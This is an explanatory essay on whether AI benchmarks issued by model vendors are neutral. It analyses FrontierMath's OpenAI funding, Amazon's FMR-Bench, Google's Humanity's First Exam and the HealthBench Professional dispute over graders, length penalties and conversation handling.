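# Neutrality of AI benchmarks issued by model vendors, and the disclosures a fair comparison needs

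## Who issues benchmarks and what neutrality requires

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models on one scale. Buyers use the scores to choose products, and companies quote them in launch announcements. Universities and research institutes write many benchmarks. Model vendors (companies that sell or distribute AI models, or products built on them) write others and include their own models in the results. If a vendor publishes only the average scores from its benchmark, nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran and graded every model in the same way.

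Unintentional bias is probably a bigger worry than cheating. A headline percentage depends on a long series of small decisions, many of which could reasonably go either way, and whoever makes them can favour one model without meaning to.

### From one question to a headline score

Suppose a benchmark of medical advice includes a message from a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asking whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A real item goes through the same steps as this invented one.

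Benchmark issuers rarely keep every question they write. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026 to test whether models get easy questions right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanity's First Exam* that they kept a candidate question only if at least one of five named models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Two of those models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. This is a sensible way to remove questions that every model already answers, and the paper is open about it. But the weak spots of those five models shaped the exam, and a different panel would have led to a different set of questions.

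Next, someone turns the question into a prompt, the text that a model receives. The prompt may ask for a short answer or leave the length open, and it may or may not mention that the reader is a patient. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, has a prompt of several hundred words, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reproduces in full. The prompt lets the model run Python code, caps each attempt at 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and forces an answer once the model has used 660,000. The cap matters much more for a model that reasons at great length than for a terse one.

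In the next step, the run, software called the test harness sends the prompt to each model, collects the answer and passes it on for grading. Whoever operates the harness picks the inference settings: the model version, reasoning effort, token limit, tools and number of attempts. A model's score is not well defined until someone fixes these settings. A vendor knows the best settings for its own model from months of work but may know a rival's only from the public documentation, so the comparison can favor the vendor's model even if nobody intends it.

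A numerical answer is easy to grade, but medical advice needs a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for a warning about bleeding, 3 for naming paracetamol as the usual alternative and 2 for telling the patient to call the clinic. Model A gives a short answer with the warning and the advice to call, and earns 7. Model B writes four paragraphs with the warning and the alternative, and earns 8. If the issuer deducts 2 points from long answers because padding is an easy way to meet more criteria, B drops to 6 and A wins. Scoring with or without the deduction is defensible. The issuer also decides who applies the rubric. This is often another language model, an AI grader, which may show self-preference, a tendency to score its own family's answers higher than their quality warrants.

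Last, the issuer combines the item scores into one number. In Humanity's First Exam, the method used greatly affects the gap between models. The top five all score between 96% and 98% on single attempts. But the questions come in families of four close variants, and the exam's main measure requires correct answers across the variants and across repeated runs. Kelly and colleagues report that the same five models, on the same questions, range from 80.5% to 92.4% on that measure, a spread of about 12 points rather than 2.

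*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark into content (the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the averaging procedure) and design (what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the evidence that it does). It proposes keeping the content private, so that vendors cannot train on it, and publishing the design. Taken literally, this would also hide the grading and averaging rules, but elsewhere the paper asks for public scoring criteria, which seems better. The division does not cover the harness or the run settings, which give an operator considerable freedom to influence the scores.

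### Issuer, funder, operator and vendor

A benchmark comparison involves four distinct roles. The issuer writes the benchmark, sets its scoring rules and publishes it. The funder pays for it. The operator runs the models and produces the scores. The vendor sells one of the models in the comparison. An organisation can hold any combination of these roles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, has long been both issuer and operator of tests of face-recognition software, and it has no competing product of its own. Truong and colleagues describe its 2006 round, in which the agency ran every vendor's software on the same data in the same environment, and no vendor saw the data beforehand. By contrast, Amazon held all four roles when it launched its model Ergo on 1 December with results from FMR-Bench, an internal test suite built on work from Amazon's own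 businesses (Amazon, 2026).

FrontierMath is a less obvious case, because a vendor funded it. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, a revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which was the first public sign of the connection.

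*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the critics' case. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed strict secrecy rules, which even barred them from emailing one another about the problems. According to the post, most of them seem to have believed that only Epoch AI would hold the answers and run the test. Some people named on the paper may not have known who was funding the benchmark.

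Epoch AI conceded much of this. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has all of their statements and all but 50 of their solutions. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. In a reply under the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that it had told only some of them, called this a mistake, and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

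Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Several commenters wanted that in writing. Others made the probably stronger point that a company can benefit from a test set without training on it, by grading experimental models on the real problems at will and keeping the design changes that raise the score. OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. The 50 reserved problems were meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch AI was still finalising them in January 2025. In a comment reproduced in the LessWrong thread, Epoch AI's lead mathematician expressed personal belief in the 25% score but said that the organisation could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

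Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. There were ordinary explanations for the gap, several of which BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* collects. The two figures may have come from different versions of the problem set, one with 180 problems and one with 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one demonstrated in December, and was tuned for chat and speed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own benchmark, said that every released version ran with less computing power. The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI inflated anything, but it strongly suggests that o3's FrontierMath score could be 25% or 10% depending on who chose the model, the computing budget and the problems.

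### Neutrality as a property of procedure

A benchmark is neutral if its rules, and the way the operator applies them, would be the same for any company's model. One way to test this is to imagine swapping the names on two models. If the operator reran a model because the connection failed halfway, would it have done the same for a rival's model? If a surprisingly low score led engineers to look for bugs in the harness, would they have looked as hard if a rival's model had scored that low?

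By this standard, the original FrontierMath arrangement fell short in one respect, whether or not OpenAI misused anything. OpenAI held the problems and most of the solutions, and a contract kept them from its competitors. The terms are different for the later *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of unsolved research problems that Schmidt Sciences supported with a grant. Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to sell it uniformly and give nobody exclusive access.

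An issuer can be neutral in this sense and still have a stake in the outcome. A vendor that fixes its rules in advance and follows them for every model has run a neutral test, even if it hopes to win. An institute with nothing to sell can still run a biased one. It might build its harness around the one vendor's interface that its engineers know best, and every other model would lose points to formatting errors. Truong and colleagues note unequal access to data even at Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes that grew out of a university project. An issuer's stake in the outcome is a reason to examine its procedure more closely.

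Validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what its issuer says it measures, is separate from neutrality. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, a month later, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, of which Epoch AI repaired 135 and removed 12. When an answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly loses credit. That is a serious failure of validity for a mathematics benchmark, and it could happen under a perfectly neutral procedure.

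Applying "the same rules" to every model can mean several things. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI systems the same 68 open mathematics problems, the same published harness and the same budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others 0%. An equal budget buys more computation from a cheap model than from an expensive one. Giving each model the same number of tokens would remove that advantage but ignore price, which buyers care about. An issuer could also run each model at the settings its maker recommends. All three rules pass the name-swapping test, provided the issuer picks one before seeing which model it helps. An issuer that tries all three and publishes the most flattering result is not neutral, even though each rule is fair by itself.

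None of this is visible in the final scores, so readers depend on what the issuer discloses. An issuer can disclose its interest, including who paid, who owns the questions and whose model is in the table. It can also disclose evidence about the procedure, such as prompts, settings, code and the individual answers with their grades. The December 2024 acknowledgement disclosed only interest, and did so incompletely, since it left out OpenAI's access to the problems. It gave readers a reason for caution but no evidence to check. The current FrontierMath page includes both kinds of disclosure. It states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and it provides the exact prompt, the token limits, the code, a record of changes and full logs of model runs on the twelve public problems. Sceptics can use this material to look for uneven treatment directly, at least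 on those twelve problems.

### Tests that their own issuers lost

Vendors often don't win their own benchmarks, which suggests that they aren't rigging them crudely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google DeepMind's exam with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and then Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Neon, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Amazon lost by much more on AI SWE, the software-engineering test in its FMR-Bench, where its model Ergo scored 65.4%, against 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

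These results are evidence against the crudest suspicion, that issuers rig benchmarks so their own models win, but they are weak evidence of neutrality. If a rival's model is truly 10 points better and the issuer's choices add 6 points to its own model's score, the rival still wins by 4, and the result looks like proof of fairness. An issuer's choices can also put its own models at a disadvantage. The panel that filtered Google's questions consisted of two Google models and one OpenAI model. If new models inherit the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, which is plausible but would need testing, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Google's models than for OpenAI's, and some of OpenAI's lead comes from the filter.

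Amazon's table is the more instructive of the two, because the comparison with direct competitors mattered more to Amazon than first place. Amazon offers Ergo as an open-weights model, which customers can download and run themselves, so it competes directly with other open-weights models, above all the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo beats all of them on Amazon's three internal tests, but Kimi leads the open-weights group on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same table.

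| Benchmark | Whose test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon, internal | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon, internal | 20.5 | 13.1 |
| Code Quality | Amazon, internal | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| DeepSWE | public | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | public | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | public | 31.5 | 29.3 |

Ergo's win on Amazon's internal tasks may reflect bias, but the averages also fit an innocent explanation. Amazon built a model for the kind of work it does, from retail to chip design, and then tested it on that work. In that case, a neutral procedure would also have produced a win, and customers whose work resembles Amazon's should perhaps trust FMR-Bench over the public tests. Amazon kept the data for its internal tasks out of Ergo's training and regards these tasks as its most objective measure. Holding out the data rules out memorised answers but not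 much else, since the developers could still have steered Ergo towards similar tasks throughout its development. To Amazon's credit, its table marks which scores came from independently run leaderboards and which from its own runs. Several of Kimi's wins over Ergo come from runs that Amazon carried out itself.

Vendors also choose which benchmarks to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom, following a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that AI companies announce the problems their systems solve but not their failed attempts, so nobody can work out a success rate. Publishing benchmarks selectively creates the same problem. If a vendor has a dozen internal benchmarks and publishes one that its model loses, readers still can't tell how the model did on the other eleven.

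### Why vendors write benchmarks

Money is one reason vendors issue benchmarks themselves, despite the suspicion this invites. Epoch AI took OpenAI's funding after approaching several possible backers, because hard problems at that scale need, in its words, "substantial resources". A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated the total cost at $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and a salary of $200,000 a year for a project lead. This is an outsider's rough guess, but the order of magnitude is believable. Running the tests costs money too. At $300 per problem, 68 problems come to as much as $20,400 for each model. These sums are trivial for a company that trains frontier models, but not for a university group. Google has also offered money to outsiders. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*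 (Rojas, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for people who find tasks that the best models still fail.

Vendors also know what people do with AI. Amazon could draw test items from real jobs inside its own businesses, which an outside institute could not easily have obtained. A company that runs a popular chatbot sees every day what users ask and where the answers go wrong. A benchmark built on such material may well be closer to real use than anything an academic would invent, which is part of the appeal of tests like HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for medical work. But this advantage also complicates neutrality, because the company has been tuning its models to satisfy the same users.

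Vendors also need new tests because old ones stop separating the best models, and a vendor then cannot tell whether its next model is an improvement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with the best models all scoring near the top. Google's exam is a response to this. When a model needed only one success in several attempts, twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored between 98.5% and 100% on the exam's question families, and the stricter scoring rule was needed to separate them.

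Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to provide sustained funding for evaluation outside the frontier laboratories, and they list Epoch AI among the organisations already doing some of this work. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a reason to take the funding proposal seriously, because OpenAI ended up owning the questions even though Epoch AI was outside the laboratories in 2024.

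## The HealthBench Professional case

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot that is free for verified doctors, pharmacists and some other clinicians in the United States. It also released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 clinical tasks, and announced that ChatGPT for Clinicians had beaten both rival models and human doctors on it. OpenAI thus issued the benchmark, ran the comparison and competed in it as a vendor. The AI grader was OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models compared and the model used in ChatGPT for Clinicians.

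The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores that OpenAI published, on a scale up to 100:

| Who answered | Vendor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (running GPT-5.4) | OpenAI | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 43.8 |
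| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | none | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.1 |

The top row, ChatGPT for Clinicians, is a product, while the other AI rows are models. It puts GPT-5.4 in a workspace that can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, and it scored 10.9 points more than GPT-5.4 alone. Anthropic, Google and xAI appear only with general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 leads the general-purpose models by only 1.1 points, with Claude second. The Decoder wrote that it was unclear how much of the product's advantage came from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

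### How an answer becomes a score

OpenAI kept 525 of 15,079 real conversations with clinicians, according to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), a paper by two employees of the medical AI company TietAI. The tasks cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for a model's weak spots, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The Decoder's account does not identify the models the doctors tested. If they were OpenAI's own, this selection probably made the test harder for OpenAI than for its rivals, much as Google's filter may have done in Humanity's First Exam.

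Each task has its own rubric, with positive points for things a good answer contains and negative points for errors. GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, checks the answer against each criterion separately. The raw score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. An answer that earns 14 of 20 positive points and loses none for errors gets 0.70.

HealthBench Professional then adjusts the score for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a medical model, gives the formula: the adjusted score is s − c(L − 2000), where s is the raw score, L is the length of the answer in characters and c is 0.0000294. On the 100-point scale, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. The answer that earned 0.70 would drop from 70 to about 64 if it were 4,000 characters long, and rise to about 73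 if it were 1,000. The benchmark score is the average over all 525 tasks.

The length adjustment discourages padding, but a clinical answer may also be long because it lists contraindications or cites its sources, and the formula penalizes those characters at the same rate. Cruz and Rey-Blanco want clinicians to check whether the penalty corresponds to answer quality, and would exempt references from it.

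### What the critics could not check

Cruz and Rey-Blanco competed on the benchmark with TietAI's system, MDIA. It passes a clinical question through seven components in sequence, most of them built on Google's Gemini models. The first gathers evidence with 14 medical tools, others reason about it, and the last ones write and check the answer. MDIA's best version scored 62.7 under OpenAI's grader, 3.7 points above ChatGPT for Clinicians, but the difference may be due to chance.

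They did not have enough information to work out what the lead meant. They say OpenAI's paper reports aggregate scores for its own and competing models, but no confidence intervals, individual answers or grader transcripts. They also say that it omits the full inference settings for the external models, and that they found no description of how OpenAI turned multi-turn conversations into input. They consider the benchmark valuable and do not accuse OpenAI of rigging it. They object that the issuer sells one of the models in the table, and that averages alone cannot rule out choices that favoured it.

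An average score can hide technical failures, as TietAI's experience with MDIA shows. In MDIA's worst run, 20 of its 525 answers were blank. Cruz and Rey-Blanco traced blank answers to Gemini, which occasionally returned nothing after certain sequences of tool calls, and they reduced the number to one by making the software retry. If those 20 questions would otherwise have scored around 60, the blanks lowered MDIA's average by about 2.3 points, twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAI's table. There is no evidence that anything similar happened when OpenAI ran Claude or Gemini. If it did, the average would only be slightly lower, but anyone looking through the individual answers would find the problem in minutes.

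### Two graders and a length cap

Cruz and Rey-Blanco could not regrade OpenAI's answers, so they graded those of their own system, MDIA, once with GPT-5.4 and once with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 1.0.50 scored 61.7 under GPT-5.4 and 67.7 under Gemini, a difference of 6 points on answers to the same 525 tasks.

For version 1.0.53, Cruz and Rey-Blanco told MDIA to keep the body of its answers under 3,000 characters by cutting "verbosity, never content". The average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The score rose by 1.06 points when GPT-5.4 graded the answers and fell by 1.86 when Gemini did. (A footnote in the paper gives the Gemini change as a rise, but the tables and the discussion give it as a fall.) They conclude that the two graders value long answers differently and the length penalty is therefore a poor stand-in for quality.

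Under the formula, cutting 1,594 characters from the average answer adds about 4.7 points regardless of content. Since the adjusted score under GPT-5.4 rose by only about 1 point, the unadjusted score probably fell by about 3.6. The shorter answers therefore seem to have met fewer of the criteria under OpenAI's grader too. Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that the cap removed no clinical content, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. This is weak evidence, because an answer can lose a lot of content without scoring zero.

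They also do not say whether the scores under Gemini include the length deduction. This matters more than it may seem. Adding the average deduction back to the GPT-5.4 scores gives roughly the following:

| MDIA version | Average length | GPT-5.4, as reported | GPT-5.4, deduction added back | Gemini 2.5 Pro, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.50 | 4,383 | 61.7 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.0.53 | 2,789 | 62.7 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

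The last two columns are within about a point of each other in both rows, and both fall when the answers get shorter. If the Gemini scores are unadjusted, the two graders agree closely on average, and nearly all of the apparent disagreement comes from applying the length formula to only one set of grades. If the Gemini scores do include the deduction, Gemini scores version 1.0.50 about 6 points higher than the other grader does, and the cap reduced MDIA's rubric credit under Gemini's grading by about 6.5 points. The close match makes the first explanation more likely, but it could be a coincidence. The individual grades would show which explanation is correct.

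Suppose Gemini is the more generous grader after all. MDIA runs on Gemini models, so self-preference would produce a higher score under Gemini. So would a grader that is lenient with everyone. Telling these apart requires a second system graded by both models, and the obvious candidate is the one at the top of OpenAI's table:

| System | GPT-5.4 as grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|
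| MDIA 1.0.53 | 62.7 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | unknown |

If Gemini gave ChatGPT for Clinicians 62, MDIA would lead by a similar margin whichever model did the grading. If Gemini gave it 67, the ranking would depend on the grader. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cannot calculate the Gemini score because they do not have the product's answers, which they invite OpenAI to publish. Adding a fixed allowance for Gemini's higher scoring would not give a sound estimate either. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on an open clinical model, compared its own grader with OpenAI's on the original HealthBench, the benchmark's 2025 predecessor, and found that the offset varied with the type of criterion.

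A complete table would show which differences come from the systems and which come from the graders. It would not show which grader is right, so Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest having clinicians grade part of the test.

### The missing half of the conversation

The largest effect in the MDIA study comes from conversation flattening, the step in which test software turns an exchange of several messages into an input for the system. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user writes more than one message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco give the example of someone who asks what the FODMAP diet is, gets an answer, and then asks for a table of permitted foods. If the software passes on only the last message, the system receives the request without the name of the diet, but the rubric still requires a table about the FODMAP diet.

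MDIA's test software originally did exactly that. From version 1.0.40 it sent the whole conversation, and the scores jumped:

| MDIA version | Input | Reasoning model | GPT-5.4 as grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.36 | last message only | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| 1.0.39 | last message only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| 1.0.40 | whole conversation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.5 | 66.0 |

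Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the effect at 6.3 points under GPT-5.4 and describe it as a gain with no changes to the agent. But that figure compares versions 1.0.36 and 1.0.40, which use different underlying models. The cleanest comparison is between 1.0.39 and 1.0.40, which both use the newer model. The gain there is 7.9 points under GPT-5.4 and 6.6 under Gemini, so the effect remains when the model is held constant, and under GPT-5.4 it is somewhat larger than the paper's headline figure. The paper's summary table mixes the two baselines, using 1.0.39 for Gemini and 1.0.36 for GPT-5.4.

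The size of the gain is believable. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that scores on the 410 single-message tasks barely changed. If the whole gain came from the other 115 tasks, their scores rose by an average of about 36 points, roughly what one would expect once a system has the context of the conversation.

They also claim that OpenAI's standard public test code, simple-evals, drops the earlier messages by default. If OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for Clinicians that way, its score of 59.0 would understate the product's performance, and MDIA's lead might disappear.

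The public code for the original 2025 HealthBench does not support this. It passes the model the full list of messages, then gives the grader that list with the model's answer added. Others who worked from OpenAI's materials also use the full conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from an independent model-testing company, describes taking both HealthBench datasets from simple-evals and sending each conversation as user and assistant turns. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the 2025 test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, gives the grader the full conversation.

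The confusion may come from OpenAI's description of the 2025 benchmark. The health-technology news site HTN quoted OpenAI as saying that the model's task is "to provide the best possible response to the user's last message". OpenAI almost certainly meant that the model responds to the last message after reading all the earlier ones.

So the fault was probably in TietAI's test software, and the 7.9 points measure its effect. The 2025 code is not proof of how OpenAI ran a product with its own interface in 2026, but it would be odd for OpenAI to have started discarding context that its earlier code preserved. If OpenAI still preserved context, Cruz and Rey-Blanco's comparison with ChatGPT for Clinicians is fairer in this respect than they feared.

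Their recommendation also holds. TietAI had a strong incentive to test MDIA well, yet it ran several versions with a fault that made a difference of nearly 8 points. An operator connecting a rival's model to its software for the first time, under a launch deadline, could easily make the same mistake and would have less reason to look for it. A sentence in the methods section stating what the model received would let readers rule out this mistake.

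### The critics as vendors

TietAI develops and operates MDIA, so Cruz and Rey-Blanco are vendors reporting that their product beat a competitor's, and their numbers deserve the same suspicion as OpenAI's. Cruz and Rey-Blanco declare this conflict of interest and ask readers to treat the results as a technical evaluation, not as independent validation.

The biggest problem is that MDIA's developers tuned it on the test. Between versions 1.0.10 and 1.0.53, they repeatedly ran the system on all 525 tasks, studied where it lost points and changed it accordingly. They added components for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology because an analysis of the benchmark showed that these specialties had the most points left to gain, and they filled those components with the kind of clinical facts that earn points under the rubrics. They chose the target answer length after plotting score against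 length on the same tasks. After two changes that looked promising on small samples lowered the full score, they decided to adopt a change only if it had passed a run on all 525 tasks.

That rule sensibly protects against noise, but it also makes the tuning more thorough. With no held-out tasks, nobody can tell how much of the 62.7 reflects better medicine rather than familiarity with these questions. MDIA would probably score lower on a fresh set. OpenAI's product may have had a similar advantage, since OpenAI had the questions before anyone else, but outsiders can't measure that either.

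Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute MDIA's whole gain to its architecture, but their evidence for this is also weak. They report that every run up to version 1.0.41 used only the first of the seven components, so specialty routing, safety checks, the final writing step and the verifier did not operate. The paper nonetheless credits the specialty router with 3.1 points and the drug-safety check with 2.2, in versions from that period. When all seven components finally ran together, in version 1.0.50, the score under Gemini was 67.7, compared with 67.4 for the last version that used only the first component. The score under GPT-5.4 rose from 57.8 to 61.7, but the new version also included several other changes.

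Cruz and Rey-Blanco disclose more than they say OpenAI did, but less than they ask OpenAI to disclose. They published analysis results in a public repository, give error estimates for most versions and devote a section to changes that failed. One of these, a formatting rule, gained 3.4 points on a preview of 50 tasks but lost about 2.5 on the full set. MDIA's prompts, its test software and the grader's transcripts for individual answers are available only on request, which makes them much harder to get than a download, especially for a competitor. Public transcripts would show whether the Gemini scores include the length deduction, which is currently unclear.

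None of this weakens the competitor's complaint that OpenAI's table lacks the information needed to check it, because that complaint doesn't depend on the quality of MDIA.

### Rerunning the benchmark

OpenAI has a good answer to part of the complaint, because the benchmark and its dataset are open and anyone who distrusts the scores can produce new ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also pointed to outside evaluations, such as Stanford's MedHELM, on which its models also rank at the top.

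This kind of openness is uncommon. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical AI benchmarks and found that only 104 came with enough material for direct reproduction. HealthBench Professional was one of four public benchmarks that passed the paper's screening. An issuer that wanted to hide a bias in how it ran rival models would take a risk by giving those rivals the questions and rubrics.

Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, tests every vendor's models on HealthBench Professional under the same public conditions. Each model answers the 525 tasks four times, for a total of 2,100 answers, with no system prompt or tools. Artificial Analysis uses OpenAI's grader prompt and the same grader as OpenAI, GPT-5.4 at low effort. A task that still fails after retries scores zero. Besides the length-adjusted score, Artificial Analysis publishes the raw score and the average answer length, so readers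 can see how much of a model's position comes from brevity.

*InclusionMed* used more repetitions, running each task eight times on each of 22 models, for 4,200 graded answers per model. The researchers set reasoning effort to "high" for 20 models and "xhigh" for two Qwen models, and left most other settings at their defaults. They retried failed requests up to ten times before counting them as failures. They treated answers blocked by a provider's safety filter the same way, which penalises vendors with strict filters. Readers can dispute that choice because the researchers disclosed it.

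In this rerun, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest on HealthBench Professional in all six named clinical specialties, from internal medicine to psychiatry, among the ten models that led *InclusionMed*'s overall index. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's strength on the benchmark depends on OpenAI running the tests. The result is much weaker evidence about the benchmark itself, because a rerun keeps OpenAI's questions, rubrics, length formula and grader. If the grader, GPT-5.4, gives higher scores to the style of its own model family, it will do so for an independent operator too. On PhysicianBench, a test by other researchers in which agents work with patient records, GPT-6 Astra passed 46% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 62%. The tasks differ too much for this gap to show bias in either benchmark, but it is a reason not to treat either one as a measure of general medical ability.

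Competitors have also run the test and published results unfavorable to their own models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives its own model 43.1 on HealthBench Professional, against 59.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, all without extended reasoning. It also shows how much the length formula can affect comparisons between vendors. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,400 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 3,100, so by the formula they lost roughly 7 points and 3 points respectively. These deductions widened the gap between the two models from about 12 points to 16. KMed-31B scores lower either way, but the adjustment could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

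A rerun is only comparable if it keeps the original grader. Inspect Evals reran the hard subset of the 2025 HealthBench on a sample of 250 conversations, using a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24, compared with 19 in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 18, up from 8, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21, up from 2. Claude gained about 18 points and Gemini only 5, and Claude moved ahead of o1, although by less than the likely error. The sample and the Gemini version had also changed, so the grader may not explain all of these differences. Still, anyone who compared such scores with OpenAI's published ones would draw false conclusions about all three models.

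A rerun that deliberately replaces the grader can still be informative if its operator documents the change. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used a panel of three graders on 610 mental-health conversations from the original HealthBench and documented every model version, prompt and setting. Its top five models scored between 61.0 and 62.7, with overlapping confidence intervals.

MDIA illustrates a drawback of openness. Once the questions and rubrics are public, every vendor can tune on them, which makes later scores harder to interpret. This is a minor problem for checking the April 2026 scores, because the models in OpenAI's table already existed.

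### A product that keeps changing

Developers can rerun the benchmark because companies sell access to their models through programming interfaces. OpenAI sells GPT-5.4 under a dated version name, GPT-5.4-2026-03-05, so a developer can send that version the same 525 conversations that OpenAI did. The answers will vary slightly by chance, but the average score should be near 48.1 if OpenAI's figure is sound and the settings match. Developers can check the scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 in the same way. If OpenAI had run a rival's model badly, the rival could show this for the price of a few thousand requests.

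This is no longer possible once a vendor withdraws a version. Inspect Evals had to test a later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google no longer offered the March 2025 version that OpenAI had used.

ChatGPT for Clinicians was difficult to retest from the start. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to verified clinicians in the United States, so Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose company runs its models from European data centres, could not simply have signed up. A cooperative American doctor could paste in the questions, but a bigger obstacle would remain. OpenAI can at any time replace parts of the product that affect its answers, including the model, its instructions and the search system. The model is bound to change because OpenAI promises users its current frontier models. The medical literature that the product searches also changes, independently of OpenAI.

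If the cooperative doctor ran all 525 tasks in December and the product scored 66, OpenAI might have improved it since April, or the April score might have been too low. The search tool might also have found pages that discuss the benchmark, now that its rubrics are public. A score of 52 would be just as ambiguous. Neither result would show whether the product earned its 59.0 in April under the same conditions as its rivals.

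The open dataset makes the ordinary models' scores much easier to check than the score that OpenAI advertised. Outsiders can check the 48.1 for GPT-5.4, but the 10.9 points that the clinical workspace added, which account for most of the product's lead over Claude, rest on answers that the April version gave once. If outsiders had those answers, they could look for blanks, regrade them with Gemini or with doctors, and compare them with MDIA's task by task. Even OpenAI could not repeat the test exactly without them, unless it has kept a working copy of the April version.

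## What an average score can and cannot show

On the same 525 HealthBench Professional tasks, MDIA scored 62.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Some of that gap may be luck. OpenAI could have kept a different 525 conversations, and either system might have answered the same questions a little better or worse on another day. Standard statistical methods can estimate how much of the gap could be due to luck, but not from the two averages alone.

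### The error in a single score

If we treat the 525 tasks as a random sample of all the questions of that kind that clinicians might ask, a system's average score on the sample estimates its average on all of them. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in this estimate. It equals s/√n, where n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task scores (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error next to every benchmark score. The average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average.

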